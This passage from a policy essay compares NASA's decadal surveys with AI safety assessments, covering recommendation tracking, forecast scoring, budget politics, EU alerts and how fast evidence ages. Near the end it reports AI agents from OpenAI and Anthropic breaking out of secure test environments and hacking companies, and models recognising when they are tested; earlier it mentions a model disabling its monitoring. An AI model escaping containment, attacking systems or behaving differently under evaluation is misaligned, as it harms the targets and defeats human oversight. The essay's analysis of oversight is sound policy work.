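In August 2026, NASA's director of planetary research asked a standing committee of the Academies to reconsider the target. In *Statement of Task*, Vander Kaaden (2026) asked whether 10% was "adequate as a metric to describe a thriving scientific community." Her slides suggest alternatives, including selection rates, the number of scientists supported and the balance between mission funding and core research. Counts of the scientists and institutions supported are more informative about the field than a percentage. For example, NASA's five rounds of planetary grants from 2019 to 2023 supported 1,109 lead scientists at 213 institutions.

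NASA has a point, because research's share of the budget can rise just because the total budget shrinks. If Congress cut the planetary budget from $3.2 billion to $2.49 billion and NASA still spent $249 million on research, the share would rise from about 8% to 10%.

Selection rates can also mislead. In Vander Kaaden's figures for exobiology, the study of life's origins and possible forms elsewhere, NASA selected 31% of 54 proposals in one round and 30% of 86 in the next. The rate barely changed, but the number of awards rose from about 17 to about 26. No single number is enough, so it is reasonable to ask for several.

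The timing is awkward, though, because the survey committee wanted an independent group to check at mid-decade whether NASA was reaching 10%. Instead, NASA has asked the standing committee whether 10% is the right thing to measure. None of its five questions is about whether it has met the target. NASA also told the standing committee to assume a research budget of $150 million a year, rising in steps to at most $250 million. It says these figures are only for this exercise, but even $250 million would be less than 8% of the 2023 planetary budget, so the standing committee won't examine what the recommended level could achieve.

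Cowing (2026) reported in *Planetary Research Program Metrics to Enable a Vital Research Community* that the standing committee would write a short report and was taking public comments until 30 October. The next planetary midterm review, due around 2027, could still answer the original question.

Vander Kaaden acknowledges that NASA's data vary widely between programs and years, and says that the agency is moving toward standard records. NASA began a yearly review of its planetary research in 2025. But outsiders have lost some spending information. According to The Planetary Society, the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was the first that did not report what NASA had spent in the last completed year.

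### What makes a recommendation checkable

A reviewer needs to know what to measure, who was supposed to act and by when. The reviewer also needs data that the responsible agency does not control. The two planetary surveys met these conditions only in part:

| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | No | Mostly, with 28 named programs and a broader total for the 10% |
| Owner | NASA | NASA's planetary division |
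| Date | Every year | "By mid-decade" |
| Data from outside the agency | No | No, though the committee asked for an independent check |

The hardest part of tracking recommendations is getting the data. In 2018, independent reviewers had to let NASA choose the method, keywords and categories, which made their review much less independent. Only a determined outsider, using a public records law, produced figures that others could recalculate.

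If an owner has good reason to change a measure, the reviewer should report the original and new measures side by side for several years and recalculate earlier years under both. Readers can then see how much of any improvement comes from the new definition.

### Advice and judgments in AI assessments

An AI assessment should record whether governments and developers followed its advice and whether its judgments about risk turned out to be right. Decadal surveys mostly need the first record, since they predict fairly little apart from costs. But a government may impose rules on an industry because an AI assessment rated a danger as likely, and it should know how often earlier assessments were right.

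The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it has none to track. It revises its findings between editions as new evidence comes in, but it doesn't mark which earlier judgments held up.

Many of those judgments could not be marked right or wrong anyway. For example, the January 2025 edition reported that experts were divided on loss of control, and that will remain an accurate account of their opinion at the time whatever happens.

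The 2024 interim edition did make a checkable projection that, if trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models published in 2023. Checking it requires knowing how much computing power the largest models of 2026 used, which developers often don't publish. If the projection proved wrong, its defenders could say that the trends had not continued. A better forecast would leave out that condition and give a probability.

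### Grading the developers

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, is the best-known attempt to track what developers do about safety. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. Outside experts grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

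In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The experts gave xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might surpass human abilities. The experts gave these grades before Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

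The index has some of the advantages of the early midterm grades. Journalists can report it in a sentence, and a company that comes last has a reason to publish more. The institute also shows the grades for each area, so readers can see that a company with a respectable average can still do very poorly on the largest risk.

The index also has the weaknesses of grades. Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that it did not count all of the company's safety work. Any grade based mainly on what companies disclose is likely to have this problem, and a careless company with good documents could score higher than a careful one that publishes little. The institute has also changed its indicators between editions, so a higher grade may not mean that a company has improved.

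A more basic difference from a midterm assessment is that the institute grades companies against its own standards, which they never accepted. The institute also has a firm position on how dangerous AI is. A company can therefore dismiss a poor grade as a disagreement about policy, even if the grade is correct. That would be harder if the grader were checking promises the company had made itself, such as the safety plans Anthropic attaches to its capability thresholds.

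### Scoring an assessment's own judgments

Forecasters already have a simple way to score probabilities, the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an AI assessment makes 20 forecasts, each with a probability of 70%. If 14 of the events occur, its average score is

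(14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21.

If only 8 occur, the score is

(8 × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.33,

which is worse than saying 50% every time. If 70% was the right probability and the events were independent, the chance of seeing 8 or fewer would be only about 0.5%. Readers could fairly conclude that the authors had been overconfident. In practice, many AI forecasts depend on how fast the technology advances, so one surprise could spoil a dozen of them at once. A reviewer should group such forecasts and treat them as less evidence than their number suggests.

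This method can't settle disputes about rare catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1%, the chance of ten years without one would be 90%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be 99%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly favor one estimate over the other. Forecasts of warning signs, such as a model disabling its monitoring during ordinary use, are easier to score.

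A successful warning can also be hard to distinguish from a mistaken one. Suppose an assessment predicts serious AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, the government pays for better hospital security, and no serious attack follows. The prediction may have been wrong, or the better security may have prevented the attacks. To tell which, a reviewer first needs to know whether the government acted, so one register should list both the predictions and what was done about each recommendation. It would also help to count attempted attacks that the new defenses stopped and to look at countries that didn't improve hospital security.

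Authors may write vaguely if they expect someone to score their forecasts. An assessment could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of scorable forecasts in each edition, including some on the largest risks.

### A sample register entry

The entry below pairs a recommendation with a judgment behind it. All the details are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The government's AI institute should test frontier models before developers release them |
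| Quantity | The share of frontier models released in the country that year that the institute had at least 30 days to test. An annex defines "frontier model" and "release" |
| Starting point and target | 50% in 2026, 90% in 2028 |
| Owner | The institute's director |
| Data | Public release dates, and test records that the national audit office checks |
| Owner's reply | Partly accepted. The director prefers to count every model tested, including older ones |
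| Result in 2028 | 9 of 12 models, or 75%. By the director's measure, the institute tested 31 models |
| Reason for the gap | Two developers refused access, and the institute lacked staff for a third model |
| Judgment behind the advice | A 70% chance that by the end of 2028 the institute will find at least one dangerous capability that a developer had missed |
| Who decides the outcome | Three outside experts, none of whom wrote the forecast or works for the institute or a developer |
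| Outcome and score | It found one in March 2028. Brier score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 |

The entry has no letter grade. A minister can see from it that the institute missed its target, and that testing two of the three missing models would require a law granting access, while testing the third would require more staff. The director's preferred measure stays in the register, but it can't replace the original one. The figure of 31 models doesn't show that three new ones were released without a test.

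A good score on one judgment means little by itself, since a single forecast can come true by luck. Scores become useful after several editions, when readers can compare a few dozen.

The assessment's staff could update the register, but people who did not write the assessment should judge the results, as in a midterm assessment. An international panel barred from giving advice can still keep the half of the register that covers its own judgments. The UN panel has not yet published its first comprehensive report, so it could write its main judgments from the start so that they can be scored.

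## Why governments follow or ignore the advice

A reviewer can show that an agency ignored a recommendation but can't make the agency follow it. A decadal survey binds neither NASA nor Congress, and it has influence only because people with some control over budgets find it useful.

### Where a survey's influence comes from

Federal law gives surveys a modest official role. A provision reproduced by govinfo requires NASA's administrator to make periodic agreements with the Academies to carry out the surveys. Under a separate one-sentence law, quoted in FindLaw's *Decadal results*, NASA "shall take into account the current decadal surveys" when it submits the president's budget request. Congress passed that law in October 2010, according to Counsel Stack's *Decadal results*. It doesn't require NASA to fund any recommended project or to explain why it left one out.

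Governments follow decadal surveys more out of self-interest than because of the law. NASA's managers asked for the survey and helped set its scope, so they rarely want to disown the result. They and their counterparts at the National Science Foundation call surveys a "guidebook" and a "blueprint," according to the National Academies. Congressional staff can compare an agency's plan with what the field requested and ask about the differences. Scientists defend the survey's whole list of requests because most of them gain something from it.

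Colleen Hartman described the survey as a sword for winning approval and a shield against cancellation. The Academies' 2015 reviewers pointed out that the shield also protects ranked projects from groups lobbying for ones that the field as a whole doesn't support. If a company asked its senator to add a spacecraft that no scientists had requested, a NASA manager who already wanted to refuse could do so more easily by replying that the money would have to come from something the survey ranked. The survey would help much less against a president who wanted to cut science spending overall.

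The 2007 Earth science survey may be the best example of a survey raising a whole budget. NASA's spending on Earth science had fallen by more than 30% in real terms since 2000. The survey committee warned in an April 2005 interim report that the national system of environmental satellites was "at risk of collapse." The full survey prompted wide press coverage and a lead editorial in the Washington Post. Berrien Moore, the survey's co-chair, recalled in a note for the National Academies that Congress began to improve the budget almost immediately. But control of Congress also changed hands in January 2007, the month the survey came out, so some of the increase might have come anyway.

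### Two attempts to halve the budget

In May 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, from $7.334 billion to $3.908 billion, according to *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*. NASA drew up plans to end 19 missions that were already flying.

Congress rejected nearly all of this. The House passed its own budget by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate followed by 82 to 15 a week later. They gave NASA science $7.25 billion, about 1% less than the year before. The Planetary Society reported that the law also requires NASA to spend no less than the stated amount on each science division, which makes it harder for the White House to withhold the money.

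In April 2026 the White House tried again, proposing a 46% cut. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s NASA Budget Backs Lunar Base, Reduces Science Funds* (2026) reported 40 canceled missions. The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub* later counted 53. The Society's analysts had to compare the request with earlier budgets line by line because the White House had left out the missions it wanted to end.

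House appropriators proposed a 17% cut instead. On 12 November, Senate appropriators released a draft that would raise science spending slightly, to $7.43 billion (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The two chambers are also divided over the National Science Foundation, with the House committee seeking a 20% cut and the Senate committee a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

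| Fiscal year | White House request | House committee | Senate committee | Final budget for NASA science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $7.25 billion |
| 2027 | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.4 billion | None as of late November 2026 |

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. NASA is funded at last year's level under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and the White House expects Congress to pass another that runs until 31 March.

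### What the surveys can take credit for

The 2010 law made no visible difference to either request. NASA can take a survey into account and still ask for half the money. In the 2027 plan for biological and physical sciences in space, for example, the division's five goals match the field's survey, but NASA would concentrate its reduced funding on two new projects (Hill Heat, *A Review of the President's Budget Request*, 2026).

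Members of Congress cite the surveys. The National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) collects the passages from the 2026 budget documents. Appropriators in both chambers told NASA to keep carrying out the surveys' recommendations, but the House committee did so while proposing to cut science by $1.33 billion. A lawmaker can praise a survey without committing money to it, so these passages are weak evidence that surveys protected NASA's total science budget.

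Congress also protected work that no decadal survey covers. The White House had proposed closing NASA's education office and halving its space technology budget, but Congress kept the office and most of the technology money. Congress seems to have been defending NASA as a whole, and it would probably have rejected most of the science cuts even without the surveys.

Several other things helped. House appropriators had wanted to move money from science to human spaceflight, but a separate law in 2025 had already given NASA billions of dollars for spaceflight, so Congress could increase one without cutting the other. The Planetary Society led a coalition of 20 organizations in a campaign that it says sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages. The society credits the campaign, but nobody can say how many votes it changed. Supporters in Congress also had arguments that didn't depend on scientific priorities.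 In a letter excerpted in NASA Watch's *House Members Push for Strong NASA Science Budget*, House members wrote about American leadership, new industries and the economy.

The surveys had more influence over how Congress divided the money:

| Program | Place in its survey | White House request for 2026 | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable Worlds Observatory, the 6-meter telescope | First among large space telescopes | $3.3 million | $150 million |
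| Uranus orbiter and probe | First among new large planetary missions | Indefinite delay | $10 million |
| Mars Sample Return | First planetary priority | $0 | $0 |
| NASA's education office | None | $0 | $143 million |

Without the astronomy survey, Congress probably would not have provided $150 million for a telescope that won't fly for many years. Congress also set aside at least $30 million at the National Science Foundation for observatories recommended in the same survey. But a top survey ranking did not save Mars Sample Return after its cost doubled, and the Senate's 2027 draft would revive it mainly as practice for sending astronauts. A high ranking also helps less when the money is spread across many grants. *NASA has Underspent on Research and Analysis for 15 Years* (Cartier, 2026) describes how research grants stayed roughly flat despite the surveys and directions from Congress.

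Even a favorable vote doesn't guarantee that an agency will act on it. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) concluded in a staff report that NASA began carrying out the proposed 2026 cuts almost as soon as the White House announced them, eight months before Congress voted. This is an opposition party's account, but congressional staff from both parties at an Academies meeting in July 2025 were unsure whether agencies would spend money as Congress intended, according to *Mars Sample Return Gets a Lifeline from House Appropriators*. The White House was then releasing NASA's funds 30 days at a time, though the Planetary Society later found no sign that it had withheld any mission's money that year.

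### NASA stops paying for its planetary groups

On 16 January 2026, the day after the Senate vote, NASA told planetary scientists that it would stop funding their eight analysis and assessment groups. In these groups, scientists who study the Moon, Mars, Venus and other parts of the solar system work out shared priorities and pass them to NASA. Scientific American reported that NASA cited recent executive orders and a tight budget, and that the decision surprised many scientists.

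In her letter, Prockter (2026), who directs NASA's planetary division, said the last NASA-funded meetings would take place by the end of April and encouraged the groups to continue on their own. Liu, Greenhagen and colleagues (2026), who chair the groups, replied that they were looking for other support.

The cut matters to surveys because the Academies' 2015 reviewers had wanted such groups to help review the state of a field before each survey. Prockter was one of the outside scientists who checked their report before publication. A future committee can still ask for white papers, but planetary scientists may agree less with one another when it does. Surveys are persuasive in large part because the scientists agree.

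Advisers outside NASA also lost support. *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026. The Academies are better protected because they are a private institution, but they still rely on agencies to pay for surveys. A government AI institute does not have this protection from the ministers it advises.

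### Which governments back the AI assessments

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The countries include China, Britain, India, Japan, France, Germany, Brazil and Kenya. The United States nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition but not for the 2026 one. In February 2026, TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the 2026 report, and that Bengio had confirmed this.

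Nominating governments don't have to accept the report's findings, respond to them or spend anything. Britain, which hosts the report, has done more, but it regulates few of the companies that train the most capable models.

American support would help even on these weak terms. A congressional aide can confront NASA with a survey because NASA paid for it, but can't easily confront an American agency with a report that the administration chose not to join.

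### Who would use an AI assessment

When NASA follows a decadal survey, it gains an argument for a larger budget. An AI assessment's findings are often less welcome. A government may learn that it should spend more on defending hospitals from cyberattacks, or slow down a company that brings in jobs and tax revenue. Developers may learn that they should delay a product. They did not ask for the assessment and, unlike NASA, can gain by discrediting it.

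Some government officials may still have reason to use an assessment. A health official who has failed to get money for better computer security could cite a finding about attacks on hospitals. The director of an AI institute could cite a relevant finding when a finance ministry proposes to close the institute. Authors could make this easier, without recommending a policy, by stating which public services a risk affects and what evidence would show that those services are prepared.

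Legislators could use the international reports' findings to challenge a minister who dismisses a risk, but not to check an agency's program, because the reports don't recommend programs.

AI experts are too divided over catastrophic risk to defend a single estimate of it, but they might agree to call for better evidence, since worried and skeptical experts both expect good measurements to support their view. Many would also gain from public money for testing and research, which would give them the same reason to cooperate as astronomers and the same temptation to recommend more spending on their own work.

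The NASA budget fight also suggests that advice needs advocates who did not write it. The Academies produced the surveys, and The Planetary Society organized the letters. If the chair of an AI assessment campaigned for a particular law, opponents could more easily portray the evidence as part of the campaign. Separate groups can make the political case, provided the assessors publicly correct any exaggerations.

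### The White House accord

An assessment could also have influence through a hook, which is a promise or law that requires someone to act when an assessor reports a problem. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a possible voluntary hook. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

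The accord covers the companies that matter most, in the country that declined to back the international report. Its deadlines are close, so anyone can soon check whether the companies met them. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may at first have no common standards to apply. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave if it dislikes the result.

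A standing assessment could make the accord more useful by advising on the standards. It could list the hazards that every audit should cover and update the list as models change. Auditors who left out a hazard would have to explain why. This would work only if the White House or the companies agreed to use the list.

### An alert under European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives scientists a stronger legal means of influencing regulators. It provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. Under Article 90, the panel may send the European Commission a "qualified alert", which must include its reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at the European level.

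The alert can start a sequence of steps:

1. The Commission may demand documents from the developer and test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it.
2. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it may require the developer to reduce the risk.
3. It may also restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it.
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

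The Commission doesn't have to take any of these steps, so it could ignore an alert much as NASA can ignore a ranking. But the experts can put a specific concern before an authority with the power to get evidence and act on it. The International AI Safety Report has no such route, though a member of the European panel could cite its findings in an alert.

### Whether legal force invites capture

Developers have little reason to influence a report that nobody has to act on, but they would have a strong reason to influence its writers if a finding could take a model off the market. Governments would also take more interest in who is appointed. Even honest experts might want much stronger evidence before stating a finding that they know will cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and that caution could be dangerous in a hazard assessment.

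The size of the problem depends on how directly the finding leads to the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model would cost its developer $500 million. If a panel's finding automatically caused the delay, preventing the finding would be worth $500 million to the developer. Now suppose that the finding only starts an investigation, which costs the developer $20 million and leads to a delay one time in five. Preventing the finding is then worth

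$20 million + 1/5 × $500 million = $120 million.

The developer has about a quarter as much at stake in the panel's decision. Much of the pressure moves to the regulator, which should be better able to withstand it. Unlike most part-time experts, a regulator has permanent staff and lawyers, must follow set procedures, and can defend its decision in court. The European law follows roughly this pattern, since the panel issues warnings and the Commission decides how to respond.

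The investigation delays action, and a dangerous model may stay in use in the meantime. Automatic consequences are therefore best kept for cheap precautions, such as the hospital security reserve in the earlier example.

Keeping the general safety report separate from decisions about individual models also helps. The report can describe a risk more freely if its wording doesn't decide whether a particular company may sell its product. Another panel, with stricter rules on conflicts of interest, can judge the product.

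Keeping an assessment non-binding would not fully protect it from outside influence either. The Academies' report on engineered crops had no legal force, yet its authors had undisclosed ties to companies with a stake in the subject. Interested parties have reason to influence even non-binding reports, because these reports affect investment, public opinion and later laws.

A duty to reply would add only a little pressure. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation after investigating an accident, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. A government could accept the same duty for the main findings of an AI assessment and state what it will do about each one. This would be stronger than the 2010 law on NASA's budget because it would produce a public answer that legislators could question.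 A minister could still send an evasive reply, as NASA did when it "partially" agreed to the target for research grants, but a reviewer would have a dated statement to compare with what the government did.

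## How long an assessment takes and how fast it goes out of date

Frontier AI can change a great deal between an assessment's evidence cut-off, the date after which it includes nothing new, and the day a government acts on it. A minister who promises to respond to an assessment within 90 days may still be responding to evidence that is a year old. Decadal surveys in astronomy are also slow, but the sky changes little while they are being written.

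### Thirteen years from first draft to last use

A sponsor and the Academies can spend a year on the statement of task. The survey takes another 18 to 24 months, and the agencies then use it for ten years. A question NASA drafted in the first month may therefore still guide its spending 13 years later.

Some advice lasts even longer. *An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys* (Pan and Trimble, 2023) reviews about 60 years of recommendations. Roughly a third of the top priorities went ahead with mostly federal money within about 15 years of the survey. Another third went ahead with mostly state, private or foreign money. The rest never happened, and Pan and Trimble add that astronomers might well not want them now.

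Old advice does little harm in astronomy because the main questions hardly change. Christopher McKee, who co-chaired the 2001 survey, told the 2012 workshop that five years of progress was too little to justify reordering a survey's priorities. He expected the question of how the universe began to remain in surveys for the next century, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013).

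Surprising evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up emerged while McKee's own committee was at work, and it changed what cosmologists most wanted to study. Congress requires NASA, under *Title 51, §20305* of the US Code, to ask each survey committee to name events, such as a large cost increase or a technical advance, that would justify reexamining its priorities early.

A survey's assumptions about budgets and agency rules go out of date much faster than its science. NASA's planetary budget fell from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion just as the 2011 survey came out. In October 2026, NASA announced in *Faster to Science* (2026) that it was changing how it runs mission competitions. By then, the Academies were already setting up the next Earth science survey, whose instructions rely heavily on those competitions.

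A sponsor that changes an assessment's scope partway through to keep it current can create problems. During the 2013 solar and space physics survey, NASA added a review of a spacecraft that it had originally told the committee to leave out, which disrupted the survey's schedule and budget.

### Two periods of silence

Surveys also lose time to two blackout periods. During the first, the White House keeps its next budget secret, so a committee may spend months fitting missions into a budget that NASA already knows is too high. During the second, the committee's recommendations are in outside review for months, and NASA can't use them to argue for money until they are published.

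In the Academies' 2015 review of the surveys, a smaller study, answering reviewers' comments took longer than collecting them. The committee sent its draft to reviewers in early March 2015, had all 12 sets of comments by early April, and finished revising the draft in late May.

The National Academies suggested that a committee could get around the budget blackout by planning from the average of several past budgets instead of guessing the next one. It could add a higher and a lower version, because science budgets can move by as much as 20% within a few years. The Academies thought the survey itself, which takes 18 to 24 months, was unlikely to get much shorter.

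An AI assessment doesn't depend on a president's budget, but developers similarly withhold information, and can use a model internally for months before releasing it. An assessment that relies on published evidence then describes models that the developer has already replaced. Keeping findings confidential during drafting is also more dangerous for an AI assessment than for a decadal survey. Assessors who find a serious hazard should report it without waiting for the rest of the assessment to pass review.

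### Eighteen months without a standing committee

The Academies' standing committees could have answered urgent questions during these gaps, but by custom the Academies suspended a field's committee while its survey was under way. They seem to have feared that an agency would get conflicting answers from the two. Suspension also saved money and spared scientists extra work.

This custom caused difficulties after the astronomy survey came out in August 2010. Within weeks, the White House science office asked the National Academies how the survey's top-ranked space telescope would complement Euclid, a European mission to study dark energy. A year later, NASA asked them to review its plan for joining Euclid. The Academies did not reestablish the astronomy committee until February 2012, 18 months after the survey, so they had to assemble a separate group for each request. Both groups answered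 quickly, but the Academies credited this largely to "a fortuitous combination of circumstances."

The 2015 reviewers concluded that a standing committee could safely keep working during a survey if it dealt only with the current program. The Academies seem to have accepted this, at least in planetary science. They appointed six new members to that field's standing committee in November 2021, months before the planetary survey came out.

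Having a standing committee does not guarantee quick advice. In 2012 the standing committees met only once a year and could not give formal advice, so the National Academies had to appoint a new group for each study. According to the Academies' *Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Autumn 2026 Meeting*, the planetary committee may now write consensus reports if a sponsor agrees and the Academies approve. Individual members and staff may also write issue papers, which summarize the evidence but are not presented as the view of the whole committee.

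An AI assessment could use the same distinction. A few named authors can describe new evidence in a couple of weeks, as long as readers don't mistake their paper for the full panel's view.

### An early warning from Earth scientists

The 2007 Earth science survey showed that a committee can publish findings before it finishes its full assessment. The committee first met in August 2004, and the agencies and Congress soon asked for an interim report. In April 2005, about eight months after starting, the committee warned that the country's environmental satellites were at risk of collapse. The full survey followed in January 2007.

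The committee could move quickly because it was describing an existing problem. It could show that the current satellites were in trouble without comparing dozens of proposed ones. Ranking 17 new missions took another 21 months.

The warning did not stop the decline. The committee wrote in the full survey that budget cuts and problems in the agencies' programs had greatly increased the risk since the interim report. But Berrien Moore, the committee's co-chair, thought the early warning had made politicians pay attention to the full survey when it came out. None of the other ten surveys completed by 2015 had an interim report, probably because nobody asked for one.

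AI assessors could separate the same two tasks, warning of a hazard as soon as they have good evidence for it and taking longer to decide which remedy to fund first.

### A formula for the age of the evidence

Suppose that an assessment's newest evidence is L months old on the day of publication, and that a new edition comes out every T months. A reader on the first day has evidence L months old. It gets one month older every month until the next edition arrives, when it is L + T months old. Over the whole cycle,

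average age = L + T/2, and greatest age = L + T.

For a decadal survey, T is 120 months. If L is six months, to allow for the review and the quiet period around it, the average age is 66 months and the maximum is 126.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) used evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, so L, the time from evidence cutoff to publication, is about two months. The previous edition came out in January 2025, so T, the time between editions, is about 12 months. A quarterly update that took a month to write and check would have an L of one month and a T of three.

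| Assessment | L | T | Average age | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decadal survey | 6 months | 120 months | 66 months | 126 months |
| International AI Safety Report | 2 months | 12 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Quarterly update | 1 month | 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The formula shows where an assessment should try to save time. If the International AI Safety Report halved its delay before publication, the average age would fall by one month. If it came out twice as often, the average age would fall by three months. Its planning phase, from February to July 2025, doesn't count toward L because the writers kept taking in new evidence for months afterward. But planning does make the question older. If the team settled the scope by July, events in the autumn could have made it look badly chosen before anyone read the report.

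These ages are also minimums. A study published in November 2025 may describe a model released that spring.

### From months to capabilities

To see what a month of delay means, it helps to know how fast AI is improving. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In METR's measurements, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and about every four months in the later part of the period. If D is the doubling time in months, evidence that is A months old understates the current length by a factor of

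2^(A/D).

The International AI Safety Report's figures fit the slower rate. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Tripling in 12 months means doubling about every seven and a half months.

Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026, quoting The Verge). If the doubling time was four months in the earlier period, it would now be about two. METR was describing only one company, so two months is better treated as a warning than as an estimate for the whole field.

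| Doubling time | Yearly report, average age | Yearly report, greatest age | Quarterly update, average age | Quarterly update, greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 4 times | 11 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 16 times | 128 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |

With a ten-year cycle, even the slowest rate and the average age give a factor of nearly 700. That rules out a ten-year cycle for describing what AI can do, though the figure is not a forecast.

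The factors apply to the length of software tasks, not to danger. A model that can work alone for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as risky, and some risks depend on a single skill that a model either has or lacks. Still, a yearly report could be behind by a factor of 4 to 11 just before its successor appears, so a reader would be right to look for something newer.

### What changed after the cut-off

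The report's cut-off was a year ago, and later events have made some of its findings out of date. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks." In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action.

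The February sentence may still be literally true, because the report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain it, and people did regain it in July. But an official who read only that sentence would have had little reason to ask whether developers' test environments were secure. The UN panel had even worse luck with its timing, because it had released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July.

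AI capabilities in cybersecurity also advanced after the report, which cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger reported that an upcoming OpenAI model had scanned the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, without human guidance. The model found 948 flaws that would let someone with limited access to a computer take fuller control, and it wrote patches that a human researcher reviewed. The two results measure different things, so they don't give a rate of progress, but a government planning its defenses would want to know about the Linux result.

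The third change concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Bengio and colleagues treated this as something that might happen by 2030, but by November METR thought it had probably already helped double Anthropic's rate of improvement.

Other findings have lasted well. The report warned that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and later tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 supported this. An assessment could therefore give each finding its own review date. A statement about what the best model can do might need checking after three months, while an explanation of how developers train models might stay accurate for years.

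### What fits into 60 to 90 days

Developers now release models much faster than anyone writes a full assessment. The International AI Safety Report took about a year from the start of planning to publication. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by early November Anthropic was two versions further on, at Mythos 5.2. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a July issue, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta.

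Governments have sometimes slowed a release to give testers more time. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it, and released it to the public on 9 July. Dario Amodei has proposed a more general delay, in which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Review alone took the Academies' reviewers and committee nearly three months in 2015, so a consensus report won't fit into that wait, but a narrower assessment could. METR published its first findings three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, and the UN panel announced its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the event.

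A possible calendar, with invented dates, might look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The assessors prepare tests, clear their staff and agree on access |
| 1 to 10 | They screen the model roughly for every major hazard |
| 11 to 45 | They study the worrying hazards in depth |
| 46 to 60 | They write a draft, and the developer corrects factual errors |
| 61 to 75 | Outside experts review the draft, and the assessors publish it |

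On this calendar, a 60-day wait would end before any outsider had reviewed the draft, while a 90-day wait would leave two spare weeks in case a test fails or a result needs repeating. Either length works only if the assessors have access from the first day. If they spend the first month negotiating a contract, they will have to cut the in-depth study, the part most likely to find something new.

Someone must also decide which models are "much stronger." A developer that made this decision alone could avoid the wait by describing a large advance as several small ones.

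### Which stages can go faster

Most of a survey's time goes into building an organization that disbands when the survey ends. A standing assessment can avoid much of this work. The UN panel took most of a year from its creation to its first report, but it won't have to repeat most of that work for the next one.

| Stage | In a decadal survey | In a standing AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Up to a year, once | A lasting mandate with a short yearly revision |
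| Choosing members | New committee each time | A pool of experts vetted in advance |
| Gathering evidence | Mostly early in the survey | Continuous |
| Checking claims | First cost estimates near the midpoint | Continuous, with rough screening first |
| Settling disagreements | Five or six committee meetings | Slow for the largest risks, quick for the rest |
| Outside review | Several months | Days for a warning, weeks for an update, longer for a full report |

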